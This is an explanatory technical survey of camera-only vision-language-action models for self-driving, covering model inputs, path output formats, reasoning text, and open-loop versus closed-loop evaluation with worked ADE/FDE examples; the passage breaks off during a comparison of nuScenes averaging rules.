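# Camera-Only Vision-Language-Action Models for Self-Driving: Inputs, Open-Loop Testing and Its Limits

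## Background: driving models that plan straight from camera images

A vision-language-action (VLA) model for driving is a neural network that takes in camera images, the car's recent motion and a coarse route instruction, and outputs the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. Camera-only versions use no laser sensors or detailed road map. Developers usually start from a general-purpose network that already handles images and text, then train it further on recordings of people driving. Much of the testing uses the same kind of recording. The model proposes a path, and a program compares it with what the human driver did, without moving a car. It is hard to tell from a good score on such a test whether the model can drive, partly because researchers test in several ways and use some terms loosely.

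### Separate modules and single networks

Engineers have traditionally built self-driving systems as modular pipelines. A perception module finds the cars, pedestrians and lane lines around the vehicle, a prediction module forecasts where other road users will go, and a planning module picks a path, which a controller converts into steering and braking. Each module passes a fixed kind of summary to the next, such as a box around every detected object. If the car brakes for no apparent reason, an engineer can check those summaries and find, for example, that the perception module detected a pedestrian who was not there.

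This modular design has drawbacks. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, point out that the modules have different goals. Engineers tune an object detector for detection accuracy, while the planner has to keep the drive safe and comfortable. The paper also notes that errors compound from one module to the next. Information is also lost at each handover. For example, a box labelled "pedestrian" doesn't record that the person is looking at a phone. Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *EMMA*, a paper from the robotaxi company Waymo, add that experts design the interfaces between modules for the situations they expect, so the interfaces may adapt poorly to new ones.

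An end-to-end driving model replaces the chain with one trained network that maps sensor input to a path or to steering and pedal commands. Training compares the final output with the desired one and adjusts every layer, from image processing to planning, to reduce the difference.

An end-to-end model can still have internal structure. UniAD, introduced by Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, detects objects, tracks them and maps the road inside the network, and organises these tasks around the final plan. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, argue that this organisation around planning is what makes a modern system end-to-end. They also warn that failures become harder to trace to a cause, and that joint training can produce a model that relies on the car's own motion or the route signal and makes too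 little use of the images. The second risk is a case of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on an easy cue that fits the training data but fails when the model drives.

### What makes a model a VLA model

A vision-language model takes one or more images and some text as input and produces text one token (a small piece of text) at a time. Its developers train it on large collections of images and text from the web, with tasks such as captioning pictures and answering questions about them. Given an image of a street, it can describe an ambulance or a closed lane. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, use the term "passive" for driving systems that merely add such a model, because the text describes the scene but is only loosely connected to what the car does.

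A VLA model closes that gap by producing actions itself. The term comes from robotics. In *RT-2* (July 2023), Brohan, Brown and colleagues trained two existing vision-language models to move a robot arm. They divided each dimension of the arm's movement into 256 steps, so one action became a short string of whole numbers, such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127". They then trained the models on a mixture of the original web data and demonstrations that 13 robots had collected over 17 months in an office kitchen. The models needed no new parts because they produced movements through the same output they had used for captions.

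Driving VLA models apply this idea to a car's path. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, write the general form as a = H(F(x)), where x is everything the model receives, F is the vision-language model and H is the part that converts F's internal result into the action a. H may be the ordinary text output, as in RT-2, or a separate component that calculates positions directly. Developers hope that knowledge from the web, for example that a siren means the car should give way, will carry over to road situations that driving recordings hardly contain.

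### What the model receives

The word "ego", common in this literature, refers to the car the model drives (the "ego vehicle"), as opposed to the other cars in the scene.

Cameras record colour, edges and lighting, which helps in recognising objects, but it is difficult to work out an object's exact distance from an image. LiDAR and radar measure distance directly. LiDAR sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a cloud of points with known positions. Radar uses radio waves and also measures how fast an object is approaching or receding. On the two cars that recorded the widely used *nuScenes* driving dataset, the LiDAR had a range of up to 70 metres and an accuracy of about 2 centimetres, while the radar had a range of up to 250 metres and measured speed to within 0.1 km/h (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019). Both are much worse than cameras for recognising objects, and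 radar locates objects less precisely than LiDAR does.

An HD map is a road map built in advance, with lane-level detail accurate to centimetres. It shows where the lanes run even when a truck blocks the view. It also helps a car locate itself. Caesar and colleagues matched live LiDAR readings against such a map and located their car to within 10 centimetres. A camera-only, map-free model has to work out distance, the speed of other vehicles and the layout of the lanes from images.

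Besides images, the model usually receives two small inputs that matter a great deal. One is the ego state, which is the car's own recent positions, speed and acceleration, given as numbers. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo dataset for end-to-end driving, supplies the past four seconds of positions at four points per second, along with velocity and acceleration. The benchmark paper *NAVSIM* (2024) instead uses "ego status" to cover speed, acceleration and the route instruction, so an experiment that removes the "ego status" may remove more than the car's motion.

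The other small input is a coarse navigation command, such as go straight, go left or go right. Without a map or a fixed route, the model needs this command because the same view of a crossroads could fit all three. In WOD-E2E, the command specifies which branch of the road to take, for instance at junctions and motorway ramps. It does not cover lane changes, steering around obstacles or speed.

The source of the command can affect a test. Many models tested on nuScenes received a command that researchers had derived from the end point of the human driver's path, which revealed part of the path the models had to predict. NAVSIM bases the command on the lane layout instead.

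### What it outputs and how it learns

A waypoint is the car's position at a set future time, and a trajectory is a sequence of waypoints. In WOD-E2E, a trajectory covers the next five seconds at four waypoints per second, in metres relative to the car. A waypoint of (12, −0.5) for one second from now means 12 metres ahead and half a metre to the right, or roughly 43 km/h. Some end-to-end models output steering and throttle directly. Chen and colleagues note that this can make the motion discontinuous and tends to tie the network to one type of vehicle, whereas a trajectory leaves steering and throttle to a separate controller.

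Most of these models use imitation learning, in which a model learns to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded drives. The most direct version, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning. Each training example pairs a recorded moment s (the images, ego state and command) with the path a that the human then drove. The model π predicts a path π(s), a loss function ℓ(π(s), a) measures how far it is from the human's path, and training minimises the average loss over the dataset. The human's path serves as the label, so nobody has to label the data by hand.

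Recordings of human driving contain few examples of a car that has drifted half out of its lane and needs to get back, because human drivers rarely drift that far. But a model that makes small mistakes will end up in such positions. The difference between the situations in the training data and those the model's own actions lead it into is called covariate shift.

### Two ways of testing

Open-loop evaluation scores a model's plan against a recorded drive. In closed-loop evaluation, the model drives in a simulator or on a road, so its actions affect what it observes next, unlike in open-loop evaluation.

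Suppose a human driver passed a line of parked cars with one metre to spare. From the same starting point, a model plans a four-second path that drifts steadily toward the parked cars and ends 30 centimetres closer to them than the human did. An open-loop test compares the two paths. With a waypoint every half second, the average gap is about 17 centimetres, which looks like a small error. The test then loads the next recorded moment, with the ego vehicle back where the human driver put it, so the drift does not carry over.

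In a closed-loop test, the car actually ends up 30 centimetres closer to the parked cars. They fill more of the frame in the next images, and the model has to produce a path that steers back. If it carries out each plan in full and repeats the same error, the gap shrinks from 100 centimetres to 70, 40 and 10, and the fourth plan ends in a collision. Real planners usually replan far more often than every four seconds, which gives them more chances both to correct a drift and to add to it. The organisers of NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), a driving competition run in simulation, give this compounding of errors as their reason for going beyond open-loop tests.

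Open-loop testing remains popular because it uses real images and real traffic, it needs no simulator, and anyone can repeat it. Closed-loop testing on real roads is expensive and risky, and simulated images and road users differ from real ones. NAVSIM falls between the two. The model produces one four-second plan, and NAVSIM moves the car along it in a simplified top-down version of the scene and checks for problems such as collisions. It is still an open-loop test by the definition above, because the other road users repeat what they did in the recording and the model gets no new images.

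### A short history

In 1988 a small neural network called ALVINN produced steering commands from a camera and a laser range finder, and in 2016 NVIDIA's PilotNet, trained on human demonstrations, steered a car on real roads from camera images. These behaviour cloning systems had no input for which turn to take until conditional imitation learning added a navigation command in 2018. Later models produced waypoints instead of steering commands, and were followed by planners built on a top-down feature map, in which the network rearranges what the cameras record into a grid seen from above. UniAD, the best-known planner of this type, won the best paper award at CVPR 2023, a leading computer vision conference, although its developers had tested it only in open loop, as *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) observes. In October 2024 Waymo introduced EMMA,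 which adapts Google's Gemini model to write out a planned path as text. Its developers named the cost of realistic sensor simulation for closed-loop testing as one of the obstacles to using it on the road. By June 2025 Jiang and colleagues could compare more than twenty driving VLA models, and *VGGT-VLA-World* (2026) lists SimLingo, OpenDriveVLA, AutoVLA and DiffVLA among the more recent ones.

Current models differ greatly in size. In early 2026, NVIDIA released Alpamayo 1, a freely available VLA model with 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). In the middle of the year, it announced a 32-billion-parameter successor in *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*. *Commit2Drive* (November 2026) uses a language model with only half a billion parameters and drives in simulation on a single consumer graphics card. According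 to NVIDIA's mid-2026 announcement, most training recipes were still open-loop, even though a car on the road always drives in closed loop.

Five test beds account for much of the evidence on these models:

- nuScenes (2019) contains 1,000 twenty-second scenes from Boston and Singapore. Its makers designed it for detecting and tracking objects, and researchers later adopted it for open-loop planning scores.
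- NAVSIM (2024) has about 12,000 test samples of real driving, chosen by removing scenes that a car could handle just by holding its speed and direction.
- WOD-E2E (2025) consists of 4,021 twenty-second segments from eight cameras, all showing situations that make up less than 0.03% of daily driving. Its scoring is open-loop.
- Bench2Drive runs models in closed loop in CARLA, a simulator with computer-generated graphics. *VECTOR-Drive* (2026) describes 44 types of traffic scenario with five routes each, and *Judge, Then Drive* (2026) puts the length of a route at about 150 metres.
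- AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source simulator, runs models in closed loop through scenes reconstructed from real recordings. *Lao Siji* (2026) uses it to compare planners from five different design families, with UniAD and AutoVLA among them.

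## How images, past motion and a command become a planned path

EMMA plans a path with a single call to a language model. Hwang and colleagues write the step as

O_trajectory = G(T_intent, T_ego, V)

G, Google's Gemini model after further training on driving data, takes the camera images V, the navigation command T_intent and the ego vehicle's recent motion T_ego, and produces the planned path O_trajectory. The T stands for text, because the command and the past motion go into the prompt as ordinary words and numbers. The path comes out the same way. Other camera-only VLA models take much the same inputs and differ mainly in the form of the path they produce and in whether they write out some reasoning first.

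### The inputs

An image encoder first converts each picture into tokens. The default encoder in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) divides an image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, computes a list of numbers for each square, and then halves the resolution in both directions. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 16 × 10 = 160 tokens. Seven cameras with four frames each would produce 4,480 tokens at every planning step, so developers limit the number of cameras and frames.

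EMMA uses cameras facing in all directions but at most four frames. Hwang and colleagues list this as a limitation, because a driver sometimes has to remember things for longer. NaiveEMMA, Xu and colleagues' baseline for WOD-E2E, uses only the current frame. A single frame doesn't show movement, so the model has to estimate the speed of other cars from cues such as brake lights. In the Alpamayo-R1 experiments, the model used only two of the recording cars' seven cameras, both facing forward, one with a 120-degree view and the other a 30-degree telephoto. Compression is another way to save tokens. NVIDIA's researchers tried an encoder that compresses images from several cameras and moments together, down to 8 tokens per image, and the planning error was 2% lower than with 160.

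Some systems process the images further before the language model receives them. *OpenDriveVLA* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) runs detection and mapping networks over the camera images, then gives the language model one token for the overall scene, one for each road user and one for the map. Like EMMA, it writes the ego state as text.

The command is the smallest input. In WOD-E2E it has only three possible values, and Xu and colleagues compute it from the route the car drove over the next 10 seconds. The model plans only five seconds ahead, so the command can be "go left" even when the whole planned path runs straight towards the junction. The model has to work out speed and lane changes from the images and the ego state.

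Some models receive a GPS point further along the route instead of a command. *AnchorVLA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both in Bench2Drive. The model completed 77.28% of the 220 routes successfully with the GPS point and 76.82% with the command, a difference of one route.

### One prompt and its answer

Hwang and colleagues publish a complete example. The prompt gives the car's position as (0, 0) and the command as going straight. It then contains ten past positions, from 4.09 metres behind the car up to the present, followed by nine speeds that rise from 0.94 to 3.98 metres per second and nine accelerations, the last of which is 0.34. The positions and speeds are consistent if the entries are 0.2 seconds apart. The accelerations match the changes in speed between entries, so 0.34 appears to mean a gain of 0.34 metres per second in 0.2 seconds, or about 1.7 m/s². The car is pulling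 away from a stop or from very low speed. The prompt ends with a request for the car's trajectory over the next five seconds.

EMMA outputs 25 positions, starting with "0.83, 0.01 and 1.72, 0.01" and ending with "31.83, 0.22". The car would be almost 32 metres ahead after five seconds and never more than 0.28 metres to one side of a straight line. That distance is between the 19.9 metres it would cover if it held its speed of 3.98 m/s and the roughly 41 metres it would cover if it kept accelerating at its earlier 1.7 m/s². In EMMA's plan, the car reaches roughly 8.5 m/s (30 km/h). Its acceleration stays below 1.7 m/s² throughout, at about 1.5 m/s² at first, about 0.5 m/s² in the middle and a little over 1 m/s² in the last second.

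The plan looks sensible, but Hwang and colleagues don't print the path the human drove, so a reader can't calculate the error. The example also doesn't show how much the images contributed, because a program without a camera could produce a similar plan by extending the past positions and leveling off the acceleration. Researchers have tested how much images contribute by removing inputs.

Because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, Hwang and colleagues sampled up to 24 paths on Waymo's motion data and kept the one with the smallest average distance to the others. The error fell as they drew more samples, but only slightly beyond about 12. On nuScenes, the same method did not significantly improve the results, which they attribute to the dataset's simpler scenes and shorter three-second horizon.

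### Ways to output a path

Writing coordinates as text needs no new model parts. Hwang and colleagues chose it so that planning, object detection and lane finding could share one language and reuse as much as possible of what Gemini had already learned. The drawback is that the outputs are long. EMMA's answer above contains 50 numbers, which the model has to produce piece by piece, in order. It can't go back to correct an early waypoint after writing a later one.

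Special action tokens shorten the output. Developers divide each quantity into equal steps, as in RT-2, but add a new token to the vocabulary for each step. For example, 256 steps between −5 and +5 m/s² would let the model express acceleration to within about 0.02 m/s². Step width limits precision, and the model still produces the tokens one after another.

A regression head is a small network that takes the language model's internal result and outputs all the coordinates at once instead of in sequence. SimLingo, a VLA model that drives in the CARLA simulator with one front camera, uses a regression head. This approach gives only one answer, which is a weakness when several may be right. If half the human drivers in the training data passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is a path down the middle, into the obstacle.

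Flow matching can represent both options. It starts from random noise and turns it into a path in small steps. In training, developers take the human's path a, draw random noise ε and pick a time t between 0 and 1. They form the mixture

a_t = t·a + (1 − t)·ε

and train a network to predict the direction from the noise to the path, which is a − ε. To plan, the network starts from fresh noise, predicts a direction, moves a tenth of the way, predicts again from the new position and so on for ten steps. If one number in the noise were −0.8 and the corresponding number in the path 0.4, each step would ideally add 0.12. Different noise can lead to different paths, so one sample may pass the obstacle on the left and another on the right. Diffusion, a closely related method, also turns noise into a path step by step.

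In Alpamayo-R1, a separate network called the action expert does the flow matching. The language model first processes the images and the car's past motion and generates a short piece of reasoning. The action expert then uses the language model's stored internal results for all of these to produce the path. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), each layer of the expert reads the stored results of the matching layer in the language model. In the released version, the expert has about 2.3 billion of the 11 billion parameters and takes ten steps to produce 64 waypoints (*OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives the breakdown).

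The expert's direct output is not waypoints but 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one for each tenth of a second. (Curvature measures how sharply the path bends; a circle with a 100-metre radius has a curvature of 0.01.) NVIDIA's researchers found that training on raw positions was sensitive to sensor noise. A few lines of arithmetic turn the pairs into positions. With speed v, heading θ and time step Δ = 0.1 seconds, the main updates are

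v_next = v + a·Δ

θ_next = θ + κ·v·Δ + κ·a·Δ²/2

where a is now the acceleration and κ the curvature. The car then moves forward along its heading at the average of the old and new speeds. At 10 m/s, with an acceleration of 1 m/s² and a curvature of 0.01, the car moves about one metre in the first step, reaches 10.1 m/s and turns by about 0.6 degrees. The result is always a path that a wheeled vehicle could roughly follow, but small errors add up along it. An acceleration that is too high by a constant 0.1 m/s² puts the car 1.8 metres too far ahead after six seconds.

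The same paper compares flow matching with a version of the model that generates the path as six learned tokens. In the open-loop test, each model produced six paths per scene, and only the one closest to the human's path was scored. The average error over about six seconds was 0.644 metres with flow matching and 0.681 metres with tokens, a 5% difference. This error reflected little of the difference between the two formats. In closed loop in AlpaSim, the flow-matching model drove an average of 1.27 km (± 0.34) between incidents that were its own fault, such as leaving the road or coming too close to another road user, compared with 0.59 km (± 0.17) for the token model. Acceleration was comfortable in 97% of the flow-matching paths and 44% of the token paths.

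NVIDIA has kept this design in later models. According to *VLADriveBench* (2026), Alpamayo 1.5 has the same architecture, with reinforcement learning added to make its text and path agree. NVIDIA describes Alpamayo 2 Super, whose weights it released in August 2026, as combining a 32-billion-parameter language model with a 2-billion-parameter diffusion action expert. The model also accepts images from cameras all around the car.

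Liu and colleagues compared output formats by keeping SimLingo's language model and training data and changing only the part that produces the path. One version wrote the path's coordinates as tokens. Another, AnchorVLA, used a single token to pick one of 100 typical paths, found by grouping similar paths in the training data. A flow-matching network then calculated a correction to add to the chosen path. The table gives the results in Bench2Drive. Driving Score is the share of a route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction.

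| Output format | Success rate | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|
| Regression head (SimLingo) | 67.27% | 85.07 |
| Coordinates as tokens | 73.18% | 89.57 |
| One typical path plus a flow correction (AnchorVLA) | 77.28% | 89.92 |

Some of this gap could be chance. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that SimLingo's success rate varies by about two points between repeated runs. AnchorVLA's ten-point lead over the regression head is too large for such variation to explain, but its four-point lead over coordinate tokens is less certain. The flow correction matters too. When Liu and colleagues had the same model generate the whole path by flow matching, instead of only correcting a typical path, the success rate was 72.73%.

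*ChainFlow-VLA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the methods differently. One network generates several candidate paths step by step, a diffusion network corrects each of them, and a scoring network picks the best. The language model's internal results only guide the corrections, and it doesn't produce a path itself.

*PixelPilot* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) marks waypoints as pixels in the camera image, and a fixed calculation converts them to positions on the road. For a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pixel 100 rows below the horizon corresponds to a point 1,000 × 1.5 / 100 = 15 metres away. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the same pixel would correspond to a point 30 metres away. A model that outputs metres has to learn this relation separately for every camera, which makes it hard to combine recordings from different cars.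 PixelPilot leaves the conversion to the fixed calculation, so developers can train on mixed recordings and supply the correct camera parameters when the model drives.

The calculation assumes that the road ahead is flat. Tang and colleagues report that road height in nuScenes varies by only 0.16 metres on average over three seconds of driving, and they compare this with a typical error of 7.6 metres for a program that estimates depth from images. But with the first camera above, a road surface 0.16 metres higher than assumed moves a waypoint 30 metres ahead by about 3 metres.

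### What the training loss measures

EMMA learns to plan the way language models learn to write. For each recorded moment, the correct answer is the path the human driver took, written as text. The model assigns a probability to each token of that answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it, and training lowers the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities (the cross-entropy loss). A token assigned a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while one assigned 0.9 adds 0.11. Waymo's largest training set for planning contained 24 million such moments, each from a different 30-second recording.

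This loss does not depend on how far a wrong prediction is from the correct one. Suppose the correct waypoint is 0.83 metres ahead and the model is unsure about the first digit after the point. The loss on that token is the same whether the model puts the remaining probability on 7 (ten centimetres off) or on 2 (sixty centimetres off). Liu and colleagues reduce this problem in AnchorVLA by sharing the credit among the several typical paths nearest to the human's. Closer paths get more credit, so a near miss is penalised less than a bad one.

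Alpamayo-R1 trains its language model with a cross-entropy loss on the reasoning text and the path, which is encoded as 128 special tokens (64 accelerations and 64 curvatures). The action expert trains with the flow-matching loss, the size of the difference between the predicted direction and a − ε. This second loss does not update the language model. The 128 tokens are meant to teach the language model about vehicle movement. When the model drives, it skips them, because generating them one by one would take far longer, and uses only the expert's path.

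None of these losses takes collisions or the edge of the road into account. A 30-centimetre error towards a row of parked cars gets the same penalty as one towards an empty lane. Some developers account for such outcomes afterwards through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out paths and gets a reward for good ones.

A model that generates a path token by token is trained to predict each token from the earlier tokens of the human's path. When it drives, it predicts from its own earlier tokens, so if one is wrong, the later ones build on the mistake. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason for adding the diffusion step, which can adjust the path as a whole.

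### From the path to steering and braking

The controller that follows the planned path is usually a conventional program outside the neural network. The distance between timed waypoints determines the speed. In the EMMA example, the first waypoint is 0.83 metres ahead and 0.2 seconds away, which requires about 4.15 m/s. The car is moving at 3.98 m/s, so the controller accelerates gently. The curve of the path determines the steering. For a car with 2.8 metres between its axles, following a curve with a 50-metre radius at low speed requires a front-wheel angle of about 3.2 degrees.

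In the AlpaSim tests of Alpamayo-R1, a model predictive controller turns the planned path into steering and acceleration commands. It uses a simple model of the car to predict where different commands would take the car over a short period, chooses the ones that keep it closest to the path, and repeats the calculation shortly afterwards. This smooths out small jumps in the plan, but it doesn't correct a path that leads to the wrong place, because the controller is designed to follow the path.

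SimLingo and AnchorVLA give the controller two lists of points instead of one. The first has 20 points spaced one metre apart and gives the path. The second has 10 points spaced a quarter of a second apart and gives the speed. The points spaced by distance still show which way to steer when the car should stand still and all the timed points fall on the same spot.

### Reasoning text before the path

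Many driving VLA models write a few sentences about the situation before they output the path. The method comes from chain-of-thought prompting, in which language models solve problems better if they write out intermediate steps. EMMA can produce four kinds of text:

- a description of the scene, such as the weather and the type of road
- the critical objects, with coordinates, for example a pedestrian at [9.01, 3.22]
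- the behaviour of those objects, for example that the pedestrian may be about to cross
- a "meta decision", which is one of twelve summaries of the plan, such as "Keep speed, then brake."

Software generated all the training examples for this text. Existing perception and prediction models identified the critical objects, and Gemini described them. A simple program computed the meta decision from the human driver's recorded speed at the current moment, one second later and three seconds later. Speed rises throughout the example path above, so the program would label it "Accelerate."

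In 2024, Hwang and colleagues measured how much each kind of reasoning text improved open-loop planning on Waymo's internal data. The scene description added nothing. Critical objects improved the result by 1.5% and meta decisions by 3.0%. The two together improved it by 5.7%, and adding the behaviour of the objects brought the total to 6.7%. The gain was larger with more training data. On a planning benchmark that they adapted from Waymo's public motion data, reasoning text lowered the error at five seconds from 0.681 to 0.664 metres. After pre-training on the much larger internal data, it lowered the error from 0.610 to 0.543 metres.

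Hwang and colleagues also found that it made little difference whether the model wrote the reasoning before or after the path. Text written after the path can't influence it, so the benefit more likely arises during training than from the text serving as steps towards the answer. The meta decision is a coarse version of the human's path, and learning to predict it may teach the model to attend to the right things. They conclude that the model can output the path first and stop there when time is short.

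Alpamayo-R1 is a more recent test of reasoning that uses text its developers designed for the purpose. They criticised earlier datasets for vague advice, such as to be cautious, and for explanations that relied on events later in the recording. For each example in their dataset, annotators or an AI model chose at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a fixed list, then named only causes visible in the preceding two seconds. The dataset covers 700,000 video segments. The table shows the open-loop error in metres over about six seconds, again for the best of six paths. The middle column is for a model that writes only short action labels, such as "gentle decelerate", before the path.

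| Model size and test | Path only | Action labels, then path | Reasoning, then path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, no route | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.955 |
| 3 billion parameters, no route | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 |
| 0.5 billion parameters, with route | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| 0.5 billion parameters, with route, difficult scenes | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 |

Reasoning gave the lowest error in every row, by 2% in the first and about 13% in the last. In the difficult scenes, the short labels alone produced about half the gain. This fits EMMA's finding that the meta decision was the most useful single component.

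NVIDIA's researchers also ran the models in closed loop in AlpaSim, on 75 difficult scenarios. The model with reasoning left the road in 11% of them (±2 percentage points) and the path-only model in 17% (±3). Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, well within the uncertainty. The distance between at-fault incidents was nearly the same (0.87 and 0.86 km). On this evidence, reasoning text helps the car stay on the road, but the test is too small to show whether it helps with other traffic.

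Ling and colleagues obtained a less favourable result with SimLingo, which can write text before outputting its path or skip the text. They ran both versions repeatedly on all the Bench2Drive routes, using about 2,000 GPU hours. The text clearly improved driving on 14.5% of the routes, made it worse on 23.6%, and had no clear effect on the rest. They then trained a very small network to decide at each moment, from SimLingo's internal state, whether to write text. This raised the success rate from 67.27% to 76.18%. With a switch trained on a different model, CriticVLA, SimLingo reached only 71.59%. Whether text helps therefore seems to depend on the model as much as on the traffic situation.

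Alpamayo-R1 compares models that received different training, while SimLingo compares two ways of running the same trained model. Reasoning could therefore help a model learn but still hinder it on many roads once it has learned. Zhou and colleagues deliberately use this distinction in OpenDriveVLA. They train it on questions and answers about driving scenes, but the finished model saves time by writing no reasoning before its path.

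### Whether the text matches the path

A written explanation is useful to an engineer only if it is connected to what the car does. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that EMMA does not guarantee this connection, although they usually found the explanations consistent with the car's actions.

The Alpamayo-R1 paper measures how often the planned path matches the model's text. A program translates the path into simple actions, such as braking or steering left, and works out from the text what the car is supposed to do. If both the speed and the steering agree, the example scores 1, and otherwise 0. After ordinary training on the recorded drives, the average was 0.62. In one case the text described stopping at a stop sign and then moving off, but the path stopped halfway and never continued. The program also gives a 0 to text it can't interpret, so some of the zeros may not be real mismatches.

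Further training with a reward for better reasoning raised the grade that another AI model gave the text from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5. However, the text's agreement with the planned path fell to 0.53, and the path moved slightly further from the human driver's. Agreement rose, to 0.85, only when NVIDIA's researchers rewarded it as well. Text can therefore become more convincing while becoming less useful to an engineer trying to understand the path.

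Even perfect agreement between the text and the path wouldn't prove that the text influences the path. Alpamayo's action expert also has access to the images and the car's past motion, so if the images contain a red light, the text and the path could both come out as "brake" even if the action expert ignored the text. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) argues more generally that agreement is necessary but not sufficient, and that one also has to check whether the reasoning fits the scene.

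To test whether the model's written reasoning affects the planned path, researchers change the reasoning and keep everything else the same. In VLADriveBench, they replace Alpamayo's reasoning with different text, leave the image information untouched, and let the action expert plan again. Reinserting the model's own text by the same procedure gave exactly the original path, so any change in the path must come from the new words. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) adds the reverse test. It removes from the image an object that the reasoning mentions, reruns the model, and measures whether both the text and the path change.

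Findings so far are mixed on whether a model's reasoning affects its planned path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites an experiment by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor inputs. The path changed 5.3 times as much when the reasoning changed as when it didn't. This is limited evidence that the reasoning influenced the path, because a large disturbance of the images could alter the text and the path independently. *Commit2Drive* cites several audits of driving models in which the reasoning often had little basis in the scene or only a weak connection to the path. *Drive the Thoughts* also cites a human evaluation of Alpamayo models, in which reinforcement learning often improved the path while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

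## Scores that measure distance from the human driver's path

The simplest way to score a planned path is to measure its distance from the path the human drove from the same starting point. A result such as "0.30 m on nuScenes" in a paper on a camera-only driving model is an average of these distances.

### From two paths to one number

Let (x_t, y_t) be the planned position at time step t and (x̂_t, ŷ_t) the human's recorded position at the same moment. The L2 error at that step is the straight-line distance between them:

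d_t = √((x_t − x̂_t)² + (y_t − ŷ_t)²)

The average displacement error over T steps and the final displacement error are then

ADE = (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_T) / T

FDE = d_T

Suppose the human holds a steady 10 m/s on a straight road, while the model plans to slow down slightly, by 0.4 m/s every second. With a waypoint every half second, the positions in metres ahead of the start are:

| Time | 0.5 s | 1 s | 1.5 s | 2 s | 2.5 s | 3 s |
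|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.00 | 10.00 | 15.00 | 20.00 | 25.00 | 30.00 |
| Plan | 4.95 | 9.80 | 14.55 | 19.20 | 23.75 | 28.20 |
| L2 error | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.80 |

The ADE is 4.55 / 6 = 0.76 metres and the FDE is 1.80 metres. If the plan were also 0.6 metres too far left at two seconds, the error at that point would be √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1.0 metre. A benchmark computes both scores for every test sample and reports the mean of each.

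These definitions vary between papers. *AI2-Active Safety* (2025) averages the errors over every time step, as above, while *DriveLM* (2023) averages only the errors at one, two and three seconds, which gives 0.93 metres in this example.

### Several good paths, one recorded path

A driver can often handle a situation in several ways, but a recording contains only one of them. Suppose a crate lies in the road 20 metres ahead of a car moving at 10 m/s. The human swerves left, and at the six waypoints the car is 0.3, 1.2, 2.1, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.5 metres to the left of its original line. Compare three other plans:

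| Plan | What happens | ADE |
|---|---|---|
| Continue straight at 10 m/s | Hits the crate | 1.85 m |
| Swerve right, as a mirror image of the human's path | Passes safely, if the right side is clear | 3.70 m |
| Brake at 3.3 m/s² | Stops 5 metres short of the crate's centre | 6.65 m |

The plan that hits the crate gets the best score. Swerving right gets exactly twice that plan's error, because the straight line runs midway between the two swerves. Braking gets the worst score because distance along the road counts as much as distance to the side, and the human was 15 metres further on by the end. The score depends on a single recorded future, which Xu and colleagues give as one reason for creating a different score for WOD-E2E, based on human ratings.

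Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, compared three planners on 151 difficult WOD-E2E scenes. For each plan, people and AI models judged whether departing from the human driver's path added a danger, such as a likely collision. The planner with the lowest ADE over five seconds (2.44 metres) added a danger in 65% of scenes, and the one with the highest (2.62 metres) in 51%. This shows that a small lead in ADE need not mean a safer planner, but the gap is so small that it is only weak evidence that lower error makes plans more dangerous. Among the plans of any one planner, larger errors tended to go with more dangers, more clearly when error was measured over five seconds than over three.

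### The nuScenes protocol

nuScenes contains 1,000 driving scenes, each twenty seconds long. In its usual planning test, a model receives up to two seconds of history and plans the next three seconds of driving. The dataset has annotations every half second, so a plan has six waypoints. Papers report the L2 error at one, two and three seconds, the mean of those three numbers, and usually a collision rate.

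nuScenes has roughly 40,000 annotated moments, of which 6,019 are for validation, and most of those 6,019 are easy. According to *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024), 5,309 come with the command to go straight, 301 with a left turn and 409 with a right turn, so an average over the whole set mainly measures driving straight ahead. The commands come from the path the human drove. In the common version described by Zhai, Feng and colleagues in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), "turn left" means that the human moved more than two metres to the left within the next three seconds.

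### Why published figures often don't match

Two rules for averaging are in use, and papers don't always make clear which one they follow. UniAD's code takes the L2 error at exactly one, two and three seconds. The code of ST-P3, an earlier camera-based planner, instead averages all the errors up to each of those times. At two seconds, for example, it reports the mean of the errors at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 seconds. Both then take the mean of their three numbers. For the slowing car above, the calculations are:

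- UniAD's rule: (0.20 + 0.80 + 1.80) / 3 = 0.93 metres
- ST-P3's rule: (0.125 + 0.375 + 0.758) / 3 = 0.42 metres

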